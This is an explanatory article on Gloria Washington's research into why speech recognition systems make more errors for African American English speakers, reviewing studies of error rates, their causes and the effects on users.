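# Gloria Washington's research on speech recognition errors for African American English speakers

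## Who Gloria Washington is and what she argues about speech recognition

Gloria Washington is a computer scientist at Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC. She studies why automatic speech recognition (ASR), the software that turns speech into text, makes more errors for people who speak African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans. She argues that this happens because developers trained these systems on recordings in which Black speech was largely missing. Many Black users now change how they talk to suit voice assistants, and she thinks the assistants should adapt to their users instead.

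Speech is only one part of her work. Her Howard University faculty page, *Gloria Washington*, lists her as an associate professor and head of the Affective Biometrics Lab. Affective computing deals with machines that register or respond to emotion, and biometrics deals with identifying people from bodily traits. According to the biography in Modern Figures Podcast's *Hey Shaniqua, what's the weather?* (2024), she has a doctorate from George Washington University, spent more than fifteen years in government service and held a postdoctoral fellowship at Clemson University, where she worked on identifying people from pictures of their ears. She came to Howard in about 2015. She also directs the university's Human-Centered AI Institute. Her team there is designing chatbots that help naval officers make decisions under stress, according to Howard University's *Howard's Human-Centered AI Institute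 Bridges Disciplines to Make AI Work for Humans*.

Her work on speech recognition includes two papers and a dataset. In *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?*, Ngueajio and Washington (2022) reviewed research on bias in these systems. In September 2023 Howard and Google announced Project Elevate Black Voices, a partnership to record AAE speech across the United States. They released about 600 hours of recordings in June 2025. In *ASR Benchmarking for AAVE*, Akomoize, Aryal and Washington (2026) reported preliminary tests of commercial systems on AAE speech.

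Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, called Washington the project's principal investigator. In its June 2025 release, Howard University called her and Courtney Heldreth of Google Research co-principal investigators and named Lucretia Williams of Howard as project lead. Washington credits Heldreth with first identifying the problem, according to *Howard And Google Partner To Improve Speech Recognition for Black Users* (2025) in The Hilltop, Howard's student newspaper. Washington's faculty page lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all sell speech recognition, among her funders, and an Amazon Research Award supported the 2022 review.

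### How a speech recogniser works

A recogniser starts from a sound wave. The software cuts the wave into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice carries at different frequencies. In the older design, which engineers call hybrid, three components then do the rest. The acoustic model links the measurements to speech sounds. A pronunciation dictionary lists the sounds that make up each word. The language model assigns a probability to every sequence of words, based on the text its builders trained it on. Out of all candidate sentences W, the recogniser outputs the one with the highest value of

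P(X | W) × P(W)

where X stands for the measured sound. The acoustic model and the dictionary supply the first factor, which is how well the sound fits the sentence. The language model supplies the second, which is how likely the sentence was in the first place.

Newer "end-to-end" systems learn to convert sound to text in a single network, though engineers often add a separate language model to improve the output. A researcher trying to find out why a hybrid recogniser failed can examine its acoustic model and language model separately, but an end-to-end system may not have these separate parts.

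Either factor can lead to errors on AAE. If the training recordings contain few speakers who drop the last consonant of "test", the system scores "tes" as a poor match for the word. If the training text contains few sentences like "he be working", the language model gives that sequence a low probability, and the system may choose "he'll be working" even when it matches the sound less well.

### African American English and code-switching

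AAE is also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Black English and Ebonics. David Green, a professor of English at Howard who worked on Elevate Black Voices, called it "a rule-governed system" in The Hilltop's *Google and Howard pair up to tackle racial disparities* (2023). The best-known example is the habitual "be". In AAE, "he be working" means that he works regularly, while "he working" means that he is at work now. Using "he be working" for a man doing a single job at that moment would be a mistake in AAE, which shows that AAE has its own rules and isn't faulty English. Mainstream American English has no equivalent verb form and needs an adverb such as "usually".

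Pronunciation follows patterns too. Speakers often simplify a group of consonants at the end of a word, so that "cold" becomes "col", and they often say "workin" for "working". Both habits also occur in other kinds of English. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) tested wav2vec 2.0, an end-to-end speech model from Meta, on the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of recorded and transcribed interviews. It found that the two habits had a small but statistically significant effect on the error rate. If either habit caused most of the errors, engineers could fix the problem by adding a few hundred spellings to a dictionary.

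AAE also varies from place to place. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) used 156 CORAAL speakers from Washington, DC, and Detroit, across four age groups and three social classes, because pronunciation may differ by city, age and class. Some Black Americans do not speak AAE, and some people who are not Black do, so a study that compares Black and white speakers measures something slightly different from one that compares AAE with another variety.

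Many AAE speakers switch between varieties of English depending on who is listening. Linguists use "code-switching" for several kinds of alternation, but here it means changing one's usual way of speaking to suit a machine.

### Word error rate

Nearly every study in this field reports a word error rate (WER). To compute it, a person first writes down what the speaker actually said. Software then lines up the system's transcript with that reference and counts the fewest changes that would turn one into the other:

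WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the speaker said. A perfect transcript scores zero. Insertions can push the score of a very bad transcript above 100%.

In an invented example, a speaker says "he be working at the crib on Sundays", where "crib" means home, and the system writes "he working at the crib on Sunday". The system has deleted "be" and substituted "Sunday" for "Sundays", which is two errors in eight words, or an error rate of 25%.

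The two errors count equally in the score but affect the meaning very differently. If the system had kept "be", writing "Sunday" for "Sundays" would hardly have mattered, because "be" already marks a habit. Without "be", the sentence seems to be about one particular Sunday. If the system had got "Sundays" right but written "crypt" for "crib", the score would still have been 25%.

Studies also use different formulas. Ngueajio and Washington report that a 2017 test by Rachael Tatman and Conner Kasten divided the number of errors, excluding deletions, by the number of words transcribed. By that formula, the invented sentence has one error in the seven words the system wrote, about 14%, and the missing "be" does not count. Chen, Adeleke and Downey, in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, make the related criticism that WER counts a word as wrong without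 distinguishing errors of sound, tone and other kinds. They prefer to count errors in the features that make up each sound. They studied two African languages, and their measure would be more useful for a dropped consonant than for a dropped "be", which is a matter of grammar.

### Her argument

Washington attributes the errors to the data that companies use to train recognisers and voice assistants. In NPR's *With new research, your smart speaker might better understand African American English*, from October 2023, the host asked whether dialect was the issue, and she replied, "It really has to do with the data."

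She had made a similar case about faces two years earlier. In National Geographic's *The battle for the soul of artificial intelligence* (2021), she said that a computer "cannot be biased" and attributed face recognition's errors on darker skin to image processing and to photo collections that came largely from college students. She had spent three years checking how diverse such collections were, going through at least a million images. But she also blamed the industry's hiring, saying there were too few diverse people involved to notice what was going wrong. In Howard University's podcast *The GenAI Revolution, Ep 2* (2024), she similarly said that voice assistants in cars fail Black drivers because companies had no Black people "in the mix" when they built the underlying systems. Her public statements tend to combine the two explanations, data and hiring. Researchers can test the effect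 of data by retraining a model on different recordings, but the effect of hiring is much harder to test.

A company can't simply gather more natural AAE from its own Black customers. According to Heldreth's announcement, Google had found that Black users shift away from AAE when they talk to voice products, so the recordings those products collect rarely contain it. A recogniser trained on these recordings works best on the adjusted speech, which gives users a reason to keep adjusting. Google's privacy rules also restrict the use of customers' speech. Heldreth published no figures on how rare natural AAE is in Google's data, but the mechanism is plausible and explains why the partners made new recordings. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) had already attributed the errors to a shortage of AAE in the training data of both acoustic models and language models, citing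 separate studies for each.

Washington also argues that the machine should do the adapting, which is a judgement about who should make the effort. Her example is a distracted driver. Washington, who comes from Missouri, told The Hilltop in 2023 that her dialect comes out when she drives. In her view, she should not have to ask "Where is the closest taco place near me?" when she would naturally say "Yo, can you find me some food?"

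A recogniser could transcribe every word of the second question in that example correctly, and the assistant could still fail to look for restaurants. Sabrina Bramwell, a graduate student on the project, ran into a similar problem in the Howard podcast when she asked Siri to get her to the crib and it offered directions to a place called "soul food crib". The software had apparently picked up the word correctly but missed its meaning. WER compares only words, so it would have shown no error. More recordings of AAE should help a recogniser with the sounds, but whether they help an assistant with "crib" depends on a different component, the one that works out what the user wants.

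Washington told NPR that, in the longer term, she hopes for a version of Siri or Alexa that can code-switch and speak AAE to users who want it to. That depends on speech synthesis and text generation, so a better recogniser alone would not achieve it. She also wants Howard's students to build such tools. In the podcast, she described more immediate aims. She wanted to run the recordings through existing assistants to show companies how badly the assistants perform, write guidelines for fair use of the data, and share what the team had learned with people working on African dialects and the speech of non-native English speakers.

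She also argued there that people without technical training should help design AI. A project needs its engineers, she said, but also "a regular person" who steps back and wonders what could go wrong. She asked how she, as a computer scientist with no grounding in sociology or psychology, could even think about AI for Black and Brown communities. In the project, for example, Green identified features of Black speech, including regional names for foods and restaurants, that the technology should recognise but an engineer might well mistake for noise.

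### The 2022 review

Ngueajio and Washington tried to collect all the research they could find on bias in speech recognition. They searched Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library and other databases for keywords related to bias or discrimination in speech and language technology, mainly in computer science, engineering and psychology. They read the results by hand, focused on work from the five years before March 2022, and sorted it into bias by race, gender and disability. The review also covers proposed remedies. To their knowledge, no earlier survey had focused on speech recognition alone and covered all three kinds of bias.

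A survey like this can show how many research groups, using different systems and speakers, found error rates that differed in the same direction. Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 test of five companies' systems, which found nearly double the error rate for Black speakers, is more convincing alongside such findings. The review cannot give a single figure for the size of the gap because the studies differ in their speakers, their software and sometimes their formula. A search for "bias" finds papers by researchers who were looking for bias, and would miss an evaluation that found no gap and never used the word. Ngueajio and Washington do not say how many papers they found or rejected, so nobody could repeat the selection exactly.

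They conclude that researchers agree the cause is training data that under-represents some groups. The studies they summarise only partly support this. One study of French broadcasts does support it. Women made up about a third of the speakers and under a quarter of the speech time, and the recogniser's error rate was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men. The same research group also varied the share of women's voices in training data from English audiobooks. Even when women read 70% of the training books, the error rate was 9.6% for women and 8.3% for men. When another team further trained its models on a more diverse collection of conversations, errors fell for everyone but the relative gap between groups did not change. None of these experiments concerned AAE, where the missing material includes grammar as well as voices, but they suggest that adding data can lower a group's error rate without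 closing the gap with other groups.

The error rates in the review also describe an earlier generation of software. OpenAI released Whisper, one of the systems in the 2026 tests, after Ngueajio and Washington had finished their search. They ended the review with a list of further work, including studying how recognition errors affect users' mood and confidence, and testing the tools then on the market more widely.

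## Tests of commercial systems on recorded speech

Ngueajio and Washington begin their account of racial bias with a test of five companies' speech recognisers, which is the main evidence in that part of their review. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran recordings of 73 Black and 42 white speakers through services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and compared the output with transcripts by human experts. Companies update these services continually, so the error rates apply to software from around 2019, not to current versions.

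### Error rates for Black and white speakers

The Black speakers came from CORAAL interviews in three places: Princeville, a rural and almost entirely African American community in North Carolina; Rochester, New York; and Washington, DC. The white speakers came from a similar collection, Voices of California, with interviews from Sacramento and rural Humboldt County. The researchers cut out clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They then paired clips from the two groups by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip, so that a difference in any of these could not produce a racial gap. That left 2,141 clips from each group, or 19.8 hours in all. (Ngueajio and Washington give 2,141 as the total, which is half the real number.)

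Averaged over the five systems, the word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a gap of 16 percentage points. Microsoft's system was the most accurate overall, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, a gap of 12 points. Apple's was the least accurate, with rates of 45% and 23%, a gap of 22 points. Apple's service transcribed speech as it arrived, while the others seemed to process the whole clip first, which may explain its higher error rates for both groups.

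The average error rate was highest for Black men, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

The averages also don't show how often a transcript was close to useless. Errors came to at least half the number of words spoken in 23% of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

### The search for a cause

Koenecke and colleagues first looked at dialect. The median error rate was 38% in Princeville and 31% in Washington, DC, but only 20% in Rochester, not far above Sacramento's 18% and Humboldt County's 15%. The review reports higher error rates in the Black speakers' locations but leaves out the Rochester exception, which is a useful clue. To measure dialect density, a linguist listened to 50 clips from each of the three CORAAL sites, counted the features of AAE pronunciation and grammar, and divided the count by the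 number of words. One 13-word clip, which ended "it done changed name", had five features and so a density of 0.38.

Average density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington, DC, and 0.047 in Rochester, and the error rates ranked the three places in the same order. Men also had a higher density than women. Errors therefore rose with the amount of AAE people used, although this alone does not show whether pronunciation or grammar caused them.

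The researchers next checked vocabulary, since a recogniser with a fixed word list cannot write a word that is missing from it. They approximated each system's list by collecting every word that appeared anywhere in its transcripts. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words that Black speakers said and 98.6% of those that white speakers said, and the other systems' lists gave similar results. Ngueajio and Washington take this as evidence against a problem with grammar. But the check covers only single words, so it would miss a problem with the grammar of "he be working", since each word would pass separately.

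To test grammar, the researchers turned to language models and a measure called perplexity. For a passage of N words it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/(N − 1)) × Σ log P(wordᵢ | all earlier words) )

with the sum running from the second word to the last. Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next words the model has to choose among. If a model gave every word in a passage a probability of one in fifty, the perplexity would be 50. Lower figures mean that the model finds the wording easier to predict.

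The companies' own language models were not available, so Koenecke and colleagues used three public ones as stand-ins. All three predicted the Black speakers' words more easily. With GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, perplexity (lower means easier to predict) was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers. But GPT-2 did badly when a sentence left out a form of "be", a common feature of AAE grammar. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". The researchers think the Black speakers' words were easier to predict overall partly because those speakers used a smaller vocabulary (5,651 different words, against 6,280 for white speakers).

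Finally, they compared 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said word for word.

| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 16 |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 11 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 10 |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 6 |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 6 |

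This is the best evidence that the errors came from the acoustic models. In a hybrid recogniser, the language model's score P(W) depends only on the words, so it is the same for two people who say the same words. Any difference in errors must then come from P(X | W), the match between the sound and the words. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that differences in pronunciation, rhythm and pitch caused the errors, probably because the training audio included too few Black speakers. They could not check the training audio, so that explanation is an inference, though a reasonable one.

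"Racial disparities in automated speech recognition" describes the racial gap as equally large on identical phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The word error rate for Black speakers was still about twice the rate for white speakers (nearer 1.5 times for Google), but the average gap fell from 16 percentage points in the full sample to about 10 on these phrases. The phrases also provide little evidence about how the systems handle African American English grammar, because a phrase qualified only if a white speaker had used it too, which excludes most of its distinctive features.

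An earlier and much smaller test also held the words constant. In *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, Tatman and Kasten (2017) compared Microsoft's Bing Speech with YouTube's automatic captions. According to the review, all 39 talkers read the same passage, and only eight were African American. YouTube's error rates showed statistically reliable differences by race and dialect, but Bing's did not, and neither system had a reliable gap between men and women. The review wrongly reports significant differences by dialect, gender and race for both systems, but it notes that voice professionals supplied the "General American" recordings, which probably made that group's results look better. With eight Black talkers, the YouTube result adds only a little evidence of a racial gap.

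### The habitual "be"

The habitual "be" of AAE sounds the same as "be" in mainstream English, so it should cause no special difficulty if the trouble lies in the acoustic models. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, collected 3,635 instances of "be" from CORAAL transcripts and removed those spoken by interviewers who were not Black, which left 376 habitual and 2,974 non-habitual instances. (The review gives the same two figures but puts the starting total at 30.) Martin and Tang ran the recordings through Google's commercial service and DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser.

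When Google's system received one utterance at a time, it transcribed 72% of the ordinary instances of "be" correctly and 33% of the habitual ones. DeepSpeech got 39% and 8% right. A transcript counted as correct only if it kept both the word "be" and its grammatical role. If a speaker said "I be in my office by 7:30" and the system wrote "I'll be in my office", the transcript would be wrong even though it contained "be", because it would describe a plan instead of a habit.

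The gap remained after Martin and Tang adjusted for speech rate, background noise, the amount of surrounding speech, errors in nearby words and differences in how hard speakers were to transcribe. Words next to a habitual "be" also had more errors. Google's error rate on the words just before it was 55%, compared with 37% before other kinds of "be". Much of that difference was associated with errors on "be" itself, and when Google's system was given the speaker's whole turn, the habitual "be" had no separate effect on neighbouring words.

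When Google's system processed the whole turn instead of a shorter recording, its accuracy rose to 77% on ordinary "be" but fell to 29% on habitual "be". A language model trained mostly on mainstream English could cause this, since more context could make it favor mainstream sentences more strongly. The pattern isn't general, though, because DeepSpeech improved on both kinds of "be" with longer recordings.

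Martin and Tang took their results as evidence of bias against AAE grammar, in addition to the acoustic bias that Koenecke and colleagues had found. The review credits Martin and Tang with showing both biases, but they did not test AAE pronunciation. People may pronounce a whole sentence differently when they use the habitual "be", so sound could still play some part, but the obvious interpretation is that the language model matters.

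The two findings are compatible because grammatical features are rare. The 150 clips that the linguist coded for Koenecke and colleagues had about one feature of AAE grammar for every 94 words, and seven times as many features of pronunciation. If a recogniser got one word wrong for each grammatical feature, grammar would add about one percentage point to the error rate. If it also got two neighbouring words wrong each time, grammar would add about three. These rough estimates suggest that grammar could explain only a small part of the average gap of 16 points, while still causing some of the errors that most distort what a person meant.

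### Region, recording quality and transcription

One of two doubts Ngueajio and Washington raise about the five-company test is that the services tested may not be the ones used in the companies' voice assistants. The doubt is fair, because Koenecke and colleagues say the services power some of the most popular voice applications without linking any of them to a particular assistant. This limits what the test shows about Siri or Alexa but does not affect the finding about the services themselves.

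The other doubt concerns region, since the Black speakers lived in the East and the white speakers in California. Koenecke and colleagues raised this themselves, but replied that error rates rose with dialect density, and that Sacramento and Humboldt County had similar error rates despite being very different places. The second reply is weak, because two Californian sites cannot show how white speakers in North Carolina would have fared.

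Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) raised a more serious challenge in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*. CORAAL combines interviews recorded by different people with different equipment. Princeville's interviewers used cassette tape, and the speech they recorded also had the highest dialect density, so a recogniser might fail there because of the dialect, the tape or both. Li and colleagues call this "confounding by provenance", because a recording's origin affects both its quality and the kind of speech on it.

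They tested Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, on CORAAL and then on a documentary in which Princeville residents talk about everyday matters, filmed by a professional crew with good microphones. Whisper's error rate was 56% on CORAAL's Princeville interviews and 29.31% on 316 utterances from the documentary. Whisper also did badly on interviews from Manhattan's Lower East Side, which were recorded digitally but without a separate microphone for the interviewee.

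The tape may not account for all of the drop from 56% to 29%. The film had different speakers, and people may talk more carefully to a film crew. The documentary is also on YouTube, and OpenAI trained Whisper on audio from the internet, so the training data could conceivably have included it. Li and colleagues also compared Princeville with two sites in Georgia, where error rates were less than half Princeville's. They justified this by saying the places are close geographically and historically. That comparison is less persuasive, because their own analysis of the transcripts found Princeville's language unusually different from the other sites'.

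When the researchers fine-tuned Whisper on CORAAL, its average error rate fell from 34.35% to 27.15% on held-out CORAAL recordings but rose to 82.07% on the film, where they had expected an improvement.

Koenecke and colleagues mentioned the cassettes but thought them unlikely to explain much of the 2020 gap. The cassettes came from Princeville, which supplied 21 of their 73 Black speakers, while the interviews from Washington, DC, and Rochester were recorded digitally in 2016. If the tape caused the whole difference between Princeville and Washington, DC, removing it would lower the Black speakers' average error rate by about two percentage points, or an eighth of the gap. If it caused the whole difference between Princeville and the California sites, the reduction would be about six points, or a little over a third of the gap. The tape's effect could also be smaller than either estimate.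 Both estimates treat medians as averages, assume that each speaker supplied a similar number of clips, and leave out any difference in microphones or rooms between the digital sites, which nobody has measured.

This problem also affects the identical phrases because X in the formula is everything the microphone picked up. Poor recordings would raise the error rate even when the words matched exactly.

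The human transcripts used for scoring introduce another uncertainty. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, obtained four professional transcripts of the same ten hours of CORAAL. When one transcript was scored against another as if it were a machine's output, the two differed by between 10% and 20%. The transcripts differed most in whether they included every "um", repetition and false start, and next most in how they wrote AAE grammar. A recogniser's measured error could change by 5% depending on which transcript served as the reference.

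Taken as percentage points, that would account for nearly a third of the 2020 gap, but only if the California transcripts happened to suit the recognisers and the CORAAL ones did not. Koenecke and colleagues had removed some of the likely differences by deleting fillers such as "um" and standardising spellings such as "gonna". Differences of style were even less likely in the identical phrases, where the gap was still about 10 points. Even if tape and transcription each had the largest effect estimated here, about five of the 16 points would remain.

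Transcription style may also contribute to the errors on AAE grammar. Rev, a transcription company, tells its workers to follow English grammar conventions while keeping "the integrity of what was spoken", which doesn't make clear how to transcribe "he be working". Heuser and colleagues found signs that both Rev's transcribers and the recogniser trained on their work tended to standardise AAE. If so, collecting more AAE recordings would not be enough, because transcribers would also have to write down what the speakers said.

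### Later tests

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, reduced the effects of regional and recording differences by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest, recorded to a consistent standard. The speakers read single words inside the frame "write ___ today", so grammar could hardly vary. In 2022 the researchers ran the recordings through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM. The average error rate was 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. The gap was 10 percentage points for both Apple and Google and 2 for Amazon, while IBM's system had a 21% error rate for both groups. Chicanx speakers (23%) and speakers from the Yakama, a Native American people of the region (21%), also had higher average error rates than white speakers.

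This supports the acoustic explanation, but with only four speakers in each group, one or two unusual voices could shift the result. Scott and colleagues also trace the racial gap mainly to vowels. Some speakers pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently, and some pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike. But too few of the errors on their word lists coincided with these patterns to support that claim. Apple's system made 1,854 errors on the Black speakers' recordings, of which ten coincided with either pattern, compared with six of 1,218 for white speakers. Vowels may well matter in ordinary conversation, where *Uneven success* (Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew, 2022) linked 20% of a Microsoft system's errors to known pronunciation differences.

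Consonant pronunciation also has a small effect. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025), dropping the last consonant of a word like "test", or saying "workin" for "working", raised the error rate by roughly two to four percentage points. The study used wav2vec 2.0, which is not a commercial service, and interviews taped in 1968 and 1969. Adding a separate language model cut the number of errors on the affected words by about a third, from 12,734 to 8,283. That figure overstates the improvement, because the researchers had trained the language model on transcripts that included the same interviews. The dropped consonants still raised the error rate after the language model was added.

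A follow-up, *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026), complicates the idea that such sounds are lost on the acoustic side. The researchers trained small classifiers on the two models' internal representations of speech. When a speaker dropped the final "t" or "d" after an "n", the representation of the "n" still held cues to which consonant was missing. The network may therefore retain the information needed to recover the word but fail to use it at a later stage. Finding these cues with a classifier does not prove that the recogniser uses them, but attributing the error to "the acoustic model" may be too simple for an end-to-end system.

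Many new recognisers rely even more heavily on language models, because developers attach a large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, to the part that processes sound. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine publicly downloadable models and found no pattern of wider racial gaps in these systems. Such a pattern might be expected if text in mainstream English were the chief problem. All nine models had their highest error rate for Black speakers. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, made errors on 8.45% of Black speakers' words and 2.79% of white speakers' words. That ratio is worse than in 2020, but the gap is under six percentage points. Whisper's large version 3 had error rates of 10.25% and 9.42%, close enough that the difference could be chance.

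The test used Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of voice commands recorded by 593 paid speakers in the United States. Ginjala and colleagues write that everyone read the same sentences, so only sound could account for the gaps. But according to *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), which introduced the collection, the speakers made up their own commands in response to broad prompts. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) also describes them as speaking rather than reading. Differences in wording could therefore explain some of the gap. The recordings are also short requests to a voice assistant, the situation in which Google found that Black users shift away from AAE. They may contain few uses of habitual "be", so the absence of a wider gap is weak evidence of how well these models handle AAE grammar.

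## Studies and reports of harm to users

Washington's public statements deal more with how speech recognition errors affect people than with error counts. In September 2023, Heldreth reported Washington's view that Black users often feel left out, or "othered", because they constantly have to adjust their speech to technology. A month later, Washington told NPR that tools which work only some of the time create "this imposter syndrome" in the Black community and at historically Black colleges. On Howard University's podcast in September 2024, she called it "dangerous" that voice assistants in cars fail to understand Black drivers, and said it could lead to "getting in a wreck".

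Washington gave no figures for these harms. They are her judgements as an expert, though the one about cars is based partly on her experience driving her own BMW. The NPR host, Ayesha Rascoe, said that her smart speaker doesn't always understand her and that she also has trouble with apps that transcribe interviews.

The podcast also recorded Siri failing to understand a user. Sabrina Bramwell asked it how far she was from "the crib", and it couldn't help. When she then asked for directions, it offered her a route to "soul food crib". Each request worked only when she asked again and replaced her own word with "home". Bramwell was giving a demonstration and may well have picked a word she expected to fail, so the exchange can't show how often this happens.

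### Changing how one speaks

The 2022 review relies on a diary study for its account of how errors affect Black users. For *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues screened 1,865 people through an online research platform and chose 30 African Americans living in or near Atlanta, Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles, New Orleans, Philadelphia or Washington, DC. During the two-week study, participants first described what worked for them and what didn't. They then logged at least three uses of voice technology over five days, with a one-minute video about each. Later they described a bad experience, re-created it on camera, and carried out a task such as emailing a colleague or getting directions to a grocery store.

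Of the 30 people, 28 (93%) said they had changed how they talked to get better results, though the review gives 90%. One man said he spoke "real clear" and left out the slang of his "regular talk". A young woman from Baltimore said having to change "how I speak and who I am" didn't feel inclusive, which is close to what Washington means by "othered".

Ngueajio and Washington caution that the study by Mengesha and colleagues may have been too small and too short to support firm conclusions. The selection of participants is a bigger problem. The study accepted only people who already believed that errors happened because of how they spoke, which gave them a reason to speak differently. A larger sample chosen the same way would make the figure more precise, but it still wouldn't apply to Black users in general. The study also had no white participants, so it can't show whether white users adjust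 their speech less.

Even in this group, participants were divided on whether they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group. Of the 28 who answered the question, 15 agreed, four were neutral and nine disagreed, eight of them strongly.

Michelle Cohn, working with Mengesha, Heldreth and Michal Lahav, measured changes in speech directly instead of relying on diary entries, which depend on people noticing how they talk, according to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024). They asked 19 Black adults who had had problems with voice technology to record the same questions as if speaking to a voice assistant, a person they knew and a stranger. In the 153 recordings, participants spoke more slowly and varied their pitch less when addressing the assistant.

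This confirms that people adjust their speech, but not that the adjustment works, because the comparison did not test how well a recogniser handled the questions. Speakers of other kinds of English also tend to slow down for machines, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether AAE speakers do so more. Speed and pitch also provide little evidence of whether people drop AAE grammar, such as the habitual "be".

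The most recent evidence comes from Liang and Wassink's *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026). Between July 2023 and August 2025, their team collected interviews and online questionnaires from 215 people in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. All described themselves as speakers of under-represented dialects, but many did not speak AAE. The Tucson group, for example, was mainly Native American. The 86 people in Atlanta, most of them Black, are the closest match to the speakers Washington studies.

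One Gulf Coast participant described putting on "my white voice" for Siri. In Atlanta, 58% said they changed how they spoke when a system failed, far below the 93% in the diary study. A lower figure might be expected because recruitment was less selective in Atlanta. The diary study also asked a different question, whether people had *ever* changed their speech. The true figure for Black users is still unknown, but both studies suggest that the habit is common.

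### Emotions and self-esteem

When voice technology made errors, 23 of the 30 diary participants felt frustrated, 17 bothered, 16 disappointed, 15 angry and ten anxious. Having to change their speech bothered 20 of them and made five self-conscious. Mengesha and colleagues point out that people report similar emotions when they feel discriminated against. The emotions alone don't show that users experienced the errors as discrimination, since anyone might get angry when a phone calls the wrong person.

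Six participants said their race came to mind when errors occurred, and six mentioned where they were from. Most blamed the technology, while five (17%) blamed the way they had spoken. These answers don't fit the claim in Mengesha and colleagues' discussion that African Americans attribute errors to their race rather than to the system.

Ngueajio and Washington list impostor syndrome among the diary study's findings, but the study did not measure it, and Mengesha and colleagues never use the term. It usually means a persistent fear that one's success is undeserved and that others will find out. Washington seems to have used it more loosely on NPR, for the discomfort of relying on technology that wasn't made with you in mind. The closest thing anyone has measured is a loss of self-esteem.

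In an experiment reported in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) tested whether a machine's errors affect people in the same way as microaggressions, which are small and often unintended racial slights. They randomly assigned 54 Black and 54 white regular users of voice technology to an assistant that made either many errors or few.

Participants joined by video call and believed they were trying out a new product. The researchers were playing prepared replies in a synthetic voice, so participants' speech could not affect the number of errors. The worse assistant got 35.7% of its replies wrong (five in 14) and the better one 7.1% (one in 14). For example, the worse assistant played Adele's "Hello" when asked for Lionel Richie's, and set a 13-second timer when asked for a 30-second one.

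Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they felt 60 emotions and moods. They also filled in questionnaires on the assistant, self-consciousness, self-esteem, and how they felt about the social groups they belonged to.

Black participants who used the assistant that made more errors were more self-conscious than those who used the better one, and had less positive emotion, lower self-esteem and a lower opinion of their social groups. They rated the assistant 4.46 on average, compared with 5.30 for the better version. That gap is nearly one standard deviation, which is large for a psychology experiment. White participants rated the worse assistant slightly higher than the better one (5.06 against 4.77), but that difference could be due to chance. Errors also lowered white participants' self-esteem, but by less.

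The researchers had also predicted more anxiety and other negative emotions among Black participants. Their summary of results lists no such increase, which is surprising because many people in the diary study reported anger and frustration.

People who already feel self-conscious about their speech may notice and record more errors, so a diary study can't easily separate cause from effect. In this experiment, participants were randomly assigned to the better or worse assistant, so the errors are the best explanation for the difference between the two groups of Black participants.

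Race could not be randomly assigned, so the difference between Black and white participants might have other causes, such as different past experience with voice assistants. Geoff Kaufman, one of the researchers, said that being misunderstood can affect "self-esteem or your sense of belonging", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants*. Wenzel and colleagues think that errors remind Black users of stereotypes about how they speak, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test this separately.

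The size of these effects may not be typical of daily life, because the researchers based the higher error rate on Koenecke and colleagues' finding of 35% for Black speakers, which was a percentage of words, not replies.

The two percentages aren't interchangeable, because a wrong word doesn't always make the reply wrong. Participants also answered the questionnaires only once, right after the session, so their answers don't show how long the effects last.

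### Repeated attempts and abandoned use

Black and white participants in the experiment heard the same errors but reacted differently. Word error rate doesn't capture this difference because it measures errors in a transcript, not their effect on the user. It also leaves out the effort of trying again. Wenzel and colleagues told participants not to repeat failed requests, but Liang and Wassink found that most people do repeat them outside the laboratory.

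| Reported by participants | Atlanta (86 people) | All four sites (215 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated what they had said | 87% | 83% |
| Stopped using the technology | 48% | 50% |
| Imitated the assistant's way of speaking | 16% | 27% |
| Felt excluded by culture, ethnicity or race | 44% | 53% |
| Felt self-conscious about their speech | 17% | 27% |

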